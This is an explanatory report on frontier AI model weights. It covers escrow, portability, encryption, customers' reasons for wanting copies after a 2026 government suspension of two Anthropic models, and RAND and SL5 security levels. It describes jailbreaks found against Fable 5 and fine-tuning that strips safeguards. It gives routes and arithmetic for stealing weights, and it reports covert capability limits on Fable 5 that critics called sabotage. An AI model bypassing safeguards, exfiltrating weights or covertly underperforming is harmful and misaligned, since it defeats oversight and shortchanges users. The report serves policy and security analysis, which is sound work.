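# Access to frontier AI model weights: escrow, portability and security

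## Model weights and what a copy of them allows

Weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. They are stored in ordinary computer files and, with the software that runs them, make up the trained model. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their most capable models, often called frontier models, on machines they control and sell use of the models over the internet. Other developers publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Some arrangements, whether in use or only proposed, fall between these two and give a customer, a regulator or a neutral third party some access to the weights or control over them without making them public. Judging these arrangements requires knowing what the files contain and what someone who has them can do.

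### From numbers to answers

A language model is a neural network, a long series of simple calculations arranged in layers. Each unit in a layer takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the result on, usually after a small further adjustment. A unit with inputs of 3 and 5 and weights of 0.2 and −0.4 computes 0.6 − 2.0 = −1.4. The weights set the strength of the connections between units, or artificial neurons, as Stanford HAI's glossary entry *What are Weights?* explains. A large model has hundreds of billions or trillions of weights.

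Training sets the values of the weights. The developer's software runs an example through the model, measures how far the output is from the correct one, adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over a very large amount of text. At the end, the developer saves the weights to a file.

Inference means running the finished model. The software loads the weights into memory, splits the user's text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and passes them through the model's layers to calculate a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the prediction. Inference doesn't change the weights, so a copy of them is complete however long the model has been in use.

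Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples, such as a hospital's notes or texts in a language that the original data barely covered. It changes the model's behaviour by changing the weights or adding a few new ones. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, noted in a 2024 report on open models that customising a model this way typically takes far less skill, money and computing power than training one from scratch.

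Most people use these models through hosted access, in which the user sends text to the provider's servers, which run the model and return only its output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access through an application such as a chatbot, access through an interface to which other software can send requests (an API), and access through an API that also lets customers fine-tune the model. The weights stay with the provider in all three cases. A customer who fine-tunes OpenAI's GPT-5 through an API, for example, can use the customised model but does not receive its weights.

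### The size of the file

To find the size of a file of weights, multiply the number of weights by the number of bits that store each one, and divide by eight, because a byte has eight bits. For one trillion weights at 8 bits each:

1,000,000,000,000 × 8 ÷ 8 = 1,000,000,000,000 bytes, or one terabyte.

A model with one trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up about one terabyte. A file of that size fits on a single portable drive and takes a little over two hours to transfer at one gigabit per second. Storing the weights at 16 bits doubles the file size, while storing them at 4 bits halves it, usually with some loss of accuracy.

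One example is Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot announced on its Kimi blog in July 2026 that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which here means weights, and the chip maker NVIDIA lists their format as 4-bit. At 4 bits each, the weights would take up 1.4 terabytes. The actual download is about 1.56 terabytes in 96 files, according to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿's *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (2026). The difference probably comes from scaling factors that the format stores beside the weights and from parts of the model stored at higher precision.

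Model weights cost almost nothing to store but are expensive to produce. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* estimates that the cost of the most expensive training run has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4. The final run is also the smaller part of the total cost. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final training of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and basic research. Anyone who obtains the weights therefore benefits from the failed experiments as well as the successful run. Spending has since grown. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives a figure of nearly $10 billion for Anthropic's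 compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, though that includes more than training.

Anyone with a copy of the weights also needs hardware to run them. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that do AI calculations, for Kimi K3. 爱范儿 calculated that holding the weights in memory would take at least 25 Mac minis with 64 gigabytes each, and that even then the model might not run at a usable speed. These requirements rule out most hobbyists, but a company or a government can rent the machines. RAND estimated in 2024 that inference cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. According to RAND, a thief would otherwise need only the model's architecture, the plan of its layers, which the weights may reveal.

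### What the holder of a readable copy can do

A readable copy is one that its holder can read, run, alter and duplicate without the developer's help. The first difference from hosted access is that nobody else can monitor how the model is used. A hosting provider can check who its customers are, log their requests, block some requests and close accounts. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that developers generally lose this central oversight once people run the weights themselves. The resulting privacy protects criminals, but it may also be the only reason a hospital or a bank wants a copy, since, as NTIA observed, it can then use the model without sharing its data with the developer.

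The holder can also remove the safeguards. Some are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs, and the holder can leave them switched off. Others are refusal behaviors that the developer trained into the weights, and fine-tuning can overwrite them. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. They conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at best make the process onerous. Fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can also erode a model's safety training by accident, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

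Hosted models have similar weaknesses. Users find prompts that get round refusals, and some have removed safeguards through a provider's own fine-tuning service, but the provider has a chance to notice and respond. Someone who holds a copy of the weights still faces limits, because fine-tuning cannot easily bring out knowledge that a model never acquired. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which removing harmful examples from the training data worked ten times better against malicious fine-tuning than defences that developers add afterwards, though it may also reduce useful abilities.

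Someone who holds a model's weights can change much more than its refusals. They can reduce the precision of the weights so that they fit on cheaper hardware, delete some of them, or merge several models into one. NTIA notes that none of these techniques requires new data. A customer with hosted access can make only the changes the provider offers.

Copying model weights takes no skill, and every copy performs exactly like the original. Copying also leaves the original unchanged, so a theft may go unnoticed. SecurityWeek reported that a capable intruder could enter, copy the weights and leave without altering them.

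The holder can also keep the model after permission ends. A provider can end hosted access by closing an account or by withdrawing the model from everybody on the same day. When a licence for a readable copy expires, the holder loses the right to use the copy but still has the file. Some people want weights for this reason. When Kimi K3 was released, the founder of the start-up OsmanticAI likened it to a local version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and urged others to download it, so that nobody could ever take his away, according to 智东西's *Kimi K3开源！2.8万亿参数砸向全球，硅谷巨头看傻了* (2026).

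### Why nobody can recall a copy

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI has also released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. Casper and colleagues report that people download it from the platform Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If a similar fault were found in that model, OpenAI could publish a better version but could not withdraw the copies people had already downloaded.

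Platforms such as Hugging Face can take files down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to casual misuse, but this does not stop a determined person from finding a copy elsewhere. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server, so no single platform could remove it. Published weights are also harder to fix, because a fix works only where the holders choose to adopt it, whereas a host can install one for all its users at once. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says that open-weight models have "no undo button", and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) draws the line between closed and open-weight models at the point where release becomes irreversible.

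These works are about publication, but the mechanism does not depend on the number of recipients. Suppose a developer gives a bank one copy under a contract that requires the bank to delete it after two years. The developer can sue the bank for a breach, but it cannot confirm that no copy remains with an employee, in a backup or with an intruder. If the file reaches the internet, the result is the same as an open release.

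According to RAND, at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly by 2024. RAND cited press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. Both statements can be true because a person who has permission to hold the file can leak it by passing it on.

### Encryption in storage, in transit and in use

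Encryption turns information into a coded form that only someone with the right key can read. A developer could hand over encrypted weights and keep the key, but whether this protects the weights depends on the state they are in. The *Confidential Computing Primer* from Cohere, a Canadian AI company, distinguishes between data at rest, in transit and in use.

Encrypting a model's weights file in storage and in transit is routine. A thief who takes the drive, or an eavesdropper on the network, gets only unreadable data. Encryption works in both cases because the file can be stored and sent without being decrypted.

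Inference multiplies inputs by weights, so the processor needs the weights' actual values. Standard encryption would replace them with unrelated values, and multiplying by those would give nonsense. The machine therefore first decrypts the weights into its memory, where, as Cohere explains, anyone with privileged access, the operating system, and the software that divides the machine among its users can traditionally read them. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* describes this as a critical window of exposure. If a model serves customers day and night, its weights are exposed almost all the time.

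Developers often want to protect model weights from the same person who has privileged access to the machine. A customer that runs a model on its own premises administers the machine, so encrypting the drive and the network does not keep the weights from that customer. The main remedy is confidential computing, which *Hardware-Enabled Security* (2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes as extending encryption to data during processing. It relies on enclaves, which are isolated areas of the hardware. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, enclaves keep data encrypted in memory and decrypt it only when a computation needs it.

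### Owning, holding, using and inspecting

Talk of "access to the weights" can refer to at least five different positions.

| Position | What the party has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Owning the weights | Legal rights to license the model and to exclude others | A developer whose files sit on a cloud company's servers |
| Holding them | A readable copy, with or without a right to it | A person who has downloaded an open-weight model, or a thief |
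| Using them | Outputs, through hosted access | A subscriber to a chatbot |
| Inspecting them | A view of the weights or the model's inner workings, on the developer's terms and with no copy to take away | An auditor at the developer's offices |
| Holding them encrypted, without the key | A file to store, copy or delete, but not to read | A company that keeps a sealed backup |

A party can easily have a copy of a model's weights without owning them, or the reverse. Anyone can download Meta's Llama 4, but Meta's licence restricts what they may do with it. A contract can state that a customer owns its customised model while the supplier keeps the only copy. If that supplier disappears, the customer has a legal claim to the model but no copy to run.

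Inspecting a model can reveal more than using it, because an auditor may study the model's internal calculations, while a subscriber sees only its answers. The important distinction is whether someone receives a copy of the weights, since a researcher who is given the file "for inspection only" still has a copy, whatever the agreement calls the arrangement.

The least familiar arrangement is to hold the weights only in encrypted form, without the key. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes a platform operator that runs the machines, the network and the storage. Others rely on this operator to keep the service available, but do not trust it with unencrypted weights, the keys to them or the contents of memory during a computation. The operator can lose or delete the file, but it cannot run the model independently. Once it obtains the key, it has a readable copy, and a later change of keys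 will not take back what it has already decrypted. An agreement to hand over encrypted weights therefore has to treat the key at least as carefully as the file.

### The conflict over copies

Customers ask for copies, or for the promise of one, because they depend on models they could lose if the supplier withdrew them or went bankrupt. Regulators and courts want to check what developers tell them. Supporters of open models want weights to be available to everyone, and in the summer of 2026 *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported on an open letter about the importance of such models. For a security team, each copy is another place from which the weights could leak irreversibly. RAND defines five security levels by the strength of the attacker each should stop. It lists additional, less secure copies among the routes to theft, along with outside vendors and people with approved access.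 RAND also observes that most uses of weights do not require flexible read access to the whole file, so a party may ask for much more than it needs.

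## The needs behind requests for weights

Customers ask for a model's weights to meet one or more of six needs: to continue if the supplier stops, keep a fixed version, take a customised model with them, check what the model is, keep data on their own premises, and be independent of a foreign government. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models, which raised most of these needs at once.

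### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use and came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. Customers had only hosted access to both models.

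At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the central passage, which required Anthropic to have a licence to export, re-export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The order also covered deemed exports, meaning giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, so it applied to foreign customers living there and to Anthropic's foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer, including Americans. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, kept running.

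The administration said it feared that hostile actors could "jailbreak" the models, or bypass their safeguards (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Researchers at Amazon had found prompts that made Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Cyber Security News (2026) reported that reviewers at the National Security Agency had also raised concerns. The administration said Anthropic failed to respond seriously to Amazon's warning (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

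Anthropic disputed almost all of this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It described a narrow jailbreak that essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company later tested eight other models, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the same exploit. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. It objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow finding, and believed that this standard would halt new releases across the industry.

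*Who pulls the plug* (2026), a note by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, finds this defence awkward because Anthropic had advertised the same technology as exceptionally dangerous. The two positions are compatible if, as Anthropic said, the jailbreak reached only harmless tasks that Fable 5 blocks as a precaution, but outsiders cannot easily check this. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted at the time that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons. It considered the most likely legal basis to be a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs a licence. The department has often sent such letters about chips bound for China, but never one this broad. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of the department's export control bureau told Congress in July that no interagency review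 had taken place and that the law required none.

People also disagreed about the motives for the order. Anthropic had refused earlier in the year to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that some people in the industry saw the order as further punishment. Others told Kahn or wrote online that a company that markets its product as a weapon should expect a government to believe that it is one.

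On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, and reserved the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June he ended the licence requirement for both models. Fable 5 returned the next day on Anthropic's own services, but customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud had to wait longer.

Customers had lost the use of both models for about eighteen days, with no transition period. Mishcon de Reya observes that most agreements with AI suppliers allow a suspension for regulatory reasons, so customers may also have had no claim for compensation. Fable 5 also came back with a new classifier, which Anthropic had trained to satisfy the government. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. When it blocks a request, it notifies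 the user and sends the request to the older Opus 4.8.

### Continuing if the supplier stops

A supplier can go bankrupt, drop a product, end a contract or receive an order like Lutnick's. Any business that has built a model into its daily work has reason to worry about this. Financial regulators require banks to show how they would carry on without an outside supplier.

In the European Union, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) sets rules for banks, insurers and other financial firms that buy digital services, which would normally include a hosted AI model. Where a service supports a critical or important function, Article 28 requires the firm to have an exit strategy. The strategy must allow for the supplier's failure, a decline in quality and the end of the contract, and the firm must be able to leave the supplier without disrupting its business or harming its clients. The firm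 must also identify alternatives, plan how to move the service and the data to another supplier or in-house, and test the plan.

Article 30 requires the contract between supplier and customer to keep the service running for an adequate transition period while the customer moves. The contract must also provide for the return of the customer's data, in an easily accessible format, if the supplier becomes insolvent or closes.

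The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024) added more detailed rules. Each contract for an important function needs a documented exit plan that is realistic and accounts for unexpected termination. Before signing, the firm must also assess whether embargoes, sanctions or similar measures could prevent a supplier outside the EU from delivering. A bank that took this assessment seriously would have listed something like the June order as a risk, although few people expected such an order to cover France or Germany.

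DORA's articles on outside suppliers and the detailed rules on exit require continuity but leave the method to the firm. Neither mentions escrow, the deposit of an asset with a third party who releases it when agreed conditions are met.

The British rules name escrow, but only as an example. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, expects firms to prepare for a "stressed exit", such as one that follows a supplier's insolvency. The PRA's *Outsourcing and third party risk management* allows a firm to bring the service back in-house, move it to a back-up supplier or use another workable method, so long as its important services continue. The firm should also "actively consider" temporary measures, such as contractual and escrow arrangements, that would let it keep using a technology after the contract ends. The PRA adds that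 such measures may be unsuitable in the long term.

The PRA's guidance also mentions step-in rights, which let a customer take over the running of a failing supplier's operation. When the PRA reviewed insurers' plans in 2019, it counted as good practice an awareness of the difficulties these rights raise when a supplier serves many customers from shared systems. A hosted AI model is such a system, and one bank could hardly take over machines that also serve the developer's other customers.

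Neither regulator asks banks to obtain weights. A bank that uses a model to summarise documents could meet the need by switching to a different model, if it has tested the switch. Customers who lost Fable 5 could fall back on Opus 4.8 the same evening. Switching works less well when a customer depends on something only one model can do. Someone other than the failed supplier then has to be able to run the same model, but that could be another hosting company rather than the customer.

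A contract cannot guarantee continued service. DORA's transition period assumes the supplier is able and allowed to keep providing it, but an insolvent company may be unable to pay for the machines, and on 12 June Anthropic could not lawfully have kept Fable 5 running for a French bank, whatever their contract said. British regulators appear to have noticed. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK financial regulators’ tone shifts on AI after frontier models access shock*, reported that officials sharpened their warnings afterwards, including about whether existing frameworks can cope with AI.

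### Keeping a fixed version

A company that has tested a model wants it to stay as it was during the test. With hosted access, however, the supplier decides when to change or retire the model. After an update, prompts that worked may stop working, and a bank's assessment of the model's errors may no longer hold. Researchers who want to repeat an experiment also want the model to stay the same. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2025), which record discussions among financial firms, AI companies and officials, list disruption from model updates as one of five main areas of risk.

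Individual users also ask for old models, often for personal reasons. The best-known case concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Many users protested, some because they had built creative projects around the older model and others because they preferred its warmth and conversational style. Within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers, but it withdrew the model from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026. OpenAI explained in its retirement notice that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, though ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users.

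Most of the protesters wanted the old model back in the menu, and OpenAI could do that without releasing its weights. The obstacle was cost, because a developer has to reserve machines and staff for every old model it continues to serve. Storing the weights is far cheaper. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic could therefore bring a model back, but the promise doesn't oblige it to let anyone use one.

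Keeping a version fixed therefore requires someone to store the weights and run them unchanged. The supplier can do both, but customers who want a copy tend to doubt that it will do so for as long as they need. With their own copy, they would not have to rely on the supplier's promise.

Even then, the weights are only part of what the customer tested. At the end of June, Anthropic announced a change to one of the classifiers that run alongside Fable 5. If the new classifier blocks a programmer's debugging request, a different model answers it, even if Fable 5's weights haven't changed. A customer who wants the service to stay the same has to ask for fixed filters and settings as well. Suppliers have good reason to refuse some of this, since a frozen version keeps its faults and a safeguard that nobody may update will eventually fail.

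### Taking a customised model away

Companies that put money and expertise into fine-tuning a supplier's model on their own records don't want to lose the result when they change supplier or the supplier retires the base model. Financial firms have a further reason to want the weights, because DORA requires their exit plans to cover moving the service elsewhere. After the June suspension, the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, called for European measures on portability, the ability to move to another supplier, in its note *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Whether data-portability law already covers trained weights is a separate question.

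What such a customer needs depends on how the supplier customised the model. If fine-tuning changed all of the base model's weights, the customised file contains practically everything in the supplier's own model, and a customer who takes it has a readable copy of a frontier model. In other cases the supplier leaves the base model unchanged and stores the changes in an adapter, a small set of extra weights. The customer could take the adapter without receiving the base model, but it would work only where somebody else runs that same base model.

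Many customers would be content with another model that does the same job. They can customise one in the same way without the supplier's weights if they have their training examples, their instructions and settings, and the tests they used to judge the result. They will have to pay for the training again, and the second model will not behave exactly like the first. A firm that taught a model its house style will barely notice the difference, but one that spent months correcting rare errors in medical coding may have to find and correct them again.

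### Checking what the model is

Banks, regulators and independent evaluators all want to understand the models they deal with. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record the concern that financial firms often know little about a model's design, changes in its performance or its update schedule, which limits their ability to assess the risks. The supplier has this information but may have commercial reasons not to share it.

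Fable 5 gave customers a new reason for suspicion in its first days because Anthropic had covertly limited the model's usefulness for AI research. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage" and that it withdrew the policy on 10 June. A customer who gets a poor answer from a hosted model cannot easily tell whether the model could do no better or the supplier had limited it.

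A customer may want only the simplest check, which is whether today's model is the one it tested in March. A short fingerprint computed from the weights file can establish this, because any change to the file changes the fingerprint. The customer doesn't need to see the file, but it does need some assurance that the fingerprint belongs to the model answering its requests.

Evaluators can learn a lot about a model's behaviour and any hidden faults by sending it questions, but some tests also require a view of its internal calculations or a version without the usual safeguards. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that evaluators will need deeper access as models become more sophisticated. It also points out that the EU's code of practice for AI developers asks for "appropriate access" without defining it. Governments have their own inspection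 powers, which vary by country.

Financial rules already give some customers a right to inspect their suppliers. Under DORA, a contract for an important function must grant the bank, an auditor it appoints and its regulator unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit. They may copy relevant documents on site if those are critical to the supplier's operations. If an inspection would affect the rights of the supplier's other customers, the parties can agree on another form of assurance. The PRA also accepts alternatives where an on-site audit would create an unmanageable risk for the supplier or its clients. A developer could argue that giving auditors a copy of its weights creates such a risk.

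Checking a model means examining it for a limited time, and the examiner doesn't need to keep it afterwards. Having the weights also wouldn't settle every doubt. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how well Fable 5's safeguards worked, and many of those safeguards are classifiers outside the model. An auditor with only the weights could have learned a great deal about the model's hacking abilities but little about how hard it was for a member of the public to use them.

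### Keeping data on one's own premises

Hospitals, banks, law firms and government agencies hold records that they are not allowed to send, or do not want to send, to another company's servers. Some want to comply with privacy law or a duty of confidentiality. Others fear that the supplier will read, lose or be forced to disclose the records. DORA requires financial firms' contracts to name the regions or countries where the supplier will process and store data, but it does not require the data to stay in the firm's own country.

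Fable 5 made the problem worse for these customers because Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for the model, so that it could study jailbreaks and shut down successful ones. The company acknowledged that this had "real costs" for its relationships with customers. These customers object to the security measure itself. A hospital may accept Anthropic's motives and still be unable to leave patients' notes on Anthropic's servers for a month.

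Some customers need to control where their data goes and who can see it. If they cannot send the data to the model, the model has to run on a machine they trust, so the weights must be on that machine. But a hospital's doctors, for example, do not need access to the weights themselves. A locked machine on site that answered their questions without revealing its weights would serve them just as well, if engineers can build one that withstands an owner who wants to open it.

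Some customers go further and want a machine with no outside connection, as the operator of a military network might. The supplier can't monitor such a machine, shut it down remotely or install a better classifier when somebody finds a jailbreak. This need is harder to reconcile with the developer's wish to supervise use of its model, even if the weights stay secret.

### Independence from a foreign government

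The June order made an old worry about American technology immediate. *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) reports that European politicians as far apart as Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands joined the calls for AI sovereignty. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* quotes concerned public figures in Britain and Canada who described access to frontier models as critical infrastructure. According to The Next Web (2026), EU officials who wanted access back had to raise the matter with the White House because Anthropic could not grant it.

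The French council treated the suspension as one in a series of similar cases. In October 2019 the software company Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela after a US executive order. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, has lost access to American digital services since the United States imposed sanctions on him in 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI were both affected in 2026. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first.

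Keeping data in the country does not meet this need. The French council warned that hosting data and computing power in France might help in negotiations with Washington but would not prevent a cut-off of American services. A data centre near Paris can run an American company's model only while that company may lawfully provide it. The same limit applies whenever someone subject to American orders controls the machines, the weights or the key that decrypts them.

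Of the six needs, this one comes closest to requiring a readable copy. A country that wants to be sure of keeping a model must be able to run it without permission from anyone whom a foreign government can command. It must also have the weights before any export restriction takes effect. The June order covered transfers of the models themselves, so sending the weights to a European customer after 12 June would have required a licence. Only a copy that had already arrived could have gone on working, and its holder would have received no updates from Anthropic while the order lasted. The holder would also have needed enough chips to run the model, and the United States restricts exports of the most advanced chips to some countries.

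Models from different developers could meet this need. The French council wants Europe to build its own frontier models and the computing capacity to train them. Britain has announced a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, and RUSI reports that a group of companies including BAE Systems plans what it calls the country's first fully sovereign frontier model. Other governments start from open-weight models, as Singapore has done with Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. A government that downloads such a model holds a readable copy that no later export order can disable.

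Reducing dependence on American models means using a weaker model, at least for now. Mishcon de Reya judged in June that no British model competed with Fable 5 or Mythos 5 and that the gap would not close quickly. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode*, a commentary from an association of privacy professionals, accepts less dependence as a long-term aim but rejects the conclusion that Europe is better off without such models today. Banks and hospitals need the strongest tools available to find and fix their vulnerabilities before attackers exploit them, and in the summer of 2026 those tools were American.

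## What security frameworks require for weights

Before a developer hands over a copy of its weights, it has to consider who might steal them from the new holder. Most developers and regulators use terms from RAND's 2024 study of weight security to describe the potential thieves and the protection needed against each. An industry group has since drafted detailed rules for RAND's highest security level, and developers and lawmakers have added their own requirements.

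### RAND's attackers, routes and levels

RAND's researchers interviewed more than 30 experts, including security staff at AI companies and specialists in government, and looked for real cases of each kind of attack. They sorted attackers into five categories of "operational capacity" by their money, skill and infrastructure. The categories range from amateurs (OC1) to the handful of operations that the most capable states give top priority (OC5).

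The researchers listed 38 routes to the weights, in nine groups. Many are familiar from ordinary hacking, such as unpatched software, stolen passwords and badly configured databases. Others involve tampering with a supplier's equipment, bribing or extorting staff, picking up signals a computer gives off, or an armed break-in. For each route, experts estimated on a scale of 1 to 5 how likely a single operation in each OC category was to succeed against an average technology company with ordinary defences. They judged eight of the routes to be beyond OC1 to OC3 operations but within reach of states. The scores are rough averages of opinion, and the experts disagreed most about what states can do. RAND suspects that it has underestimated state capabilities, because most state operations never become public.

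The security levels follow from these scores. SL1 should stop OC1 attackers, SL2 should stop OC2 attackers, and so on. A protective measure generally first appears at the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use the route it blocks, and each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Basic encryption, access controls and logs, multifactor authentication |
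| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, managed encryption keys, tracking of every copy on the network, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access only through software that hinders copying, approval by several people, a programme against insider threats, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on the rate of output, confidential computing, four layers |
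| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, no recovery route for lost keys, eight layers |

Restrictions on copies start as low as SL2, which requires an organisation to gather all its copies on a limited number of monitored machines. RAND considers this a precondition for many other controls. At SL3, even authorised users can access the weights only through restrictive software. Some of the experts wanted to limit access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought such a limit unnecessary or unworkable.

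RAND illustrates the risk of spare copies with past losses of data. A thief stole a laptop on which a US government employee kept records of 17.5 million veterans and serving soldiers. In 2017 a Heathrow Airport employee dropped an unencrypted USB stick in the street. It held details of security patrols and the plans for protecting the Queen. Defences around the main copy make no difference in such cases. RAND likewise says of its security levels in general that strong protection against one route does not compensate for a gap in another.

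Some organisations give their legal or compliance staff "break glass" access for emergencies. RAND is particularly concerned about this access because it bypasses many other defences and often belongs to departments with little technical experience. SL5 rules out any alternative way to recover a key, so an escrow arrangement in which a trustee holds a key in case the developer fails seems incompatible with SL5 as RAND wrote it.

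RAND doesn't forbid copies outside the developer's control. One of the five settings it considered is on-premises deployment, in which another organisation runs the model independently. But a developer can hardly claim SL3 for its weights if a customer holds the same file at SL1. The study covers only the theft of weights, not of training methods and other algorithmic insights, which RAND examined in a separate 2026 report.

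### The 2026 standard for SL5

Nobody could reach SL5 when RAND defined it. Its researchers expected that this would require help from national security agencies and equipment that did not yet exist. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It concedes in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that, on the present path, companies will probably automate AI research before they reach this level.

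Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published the first draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March, after consulting security staff at frontier developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. They plan for an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft deals mainly with what a company must start years in advance, such as secure buildings, custom chips and staff vetting. A later online edition, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which the project updated in June, contains 43 controls in ten families.

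The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls. The catalogue leaves blanks for each organisation to fill in, and an overlay fills some of them and adds guidance. For example, one control requires two people to authorise certain actions but leaves the choice of actions open. The overlay emphasises operations that involve protected models or the keys to them, and requires at least one of the two people to belong to the most thoroughly vetted group of staff.

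The strictest rules apply to what the draft calls weight enclaves, which are isolated parts of a network that itself has no connection to the outside world. They are much larger than the hardware enclaves inside a chip. All systems that need direct access to the weights run in weight enclaves, and they run only code that staff have tested and signed. A company may have several weight enclaves, but each must fit inside a single facility, and no network may link one directly to another. Anything too large for the permitted outgoing connection, including a full set of weights, must travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

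Hardware limits the speed of that outgoing connection. Each company chooses its own limit, but a simple example shows the effect. At one megabit per second, one terabyte of weights takes

8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 1,000,000 bits per second = 8,000,000 seconds, or about 93 days.

A limit of one megabit per second still allows roughly 30,000 tokens of text per second, so it slows theft far more than ordinary use, even if nobody notices the theft. This depends on the weights being much larger than the legitimate output. A 10-gigabyte model could be copied over the same connection in less than a day.

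The rules for buildings and staff come largely from practices for protecting classified information. The weights stay in sealed, shielded rooms where nobody may bring a wireless device. Employees are divided into five tiers, and only those in the top tier may enter without an escort. Two authorised people must be present at all times. The company rescreens the lowest tier every 18 months and the highest every 13. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting can catch a skilled foreign agent, and leave open whether governments would have to help.

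Very few customers could meet these requirements. A bank wanting its own copy under SL5 would need a shielded building, a vetted workforce and a courier. But the draft applies only to models that the developer selects for this protection. Its main purpose is to protect AI systems that do research inside the company. It has no public-facing components, and RAND had already noted that companies would need further research before they could serve customers from a model at SL5.

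### What developers promise

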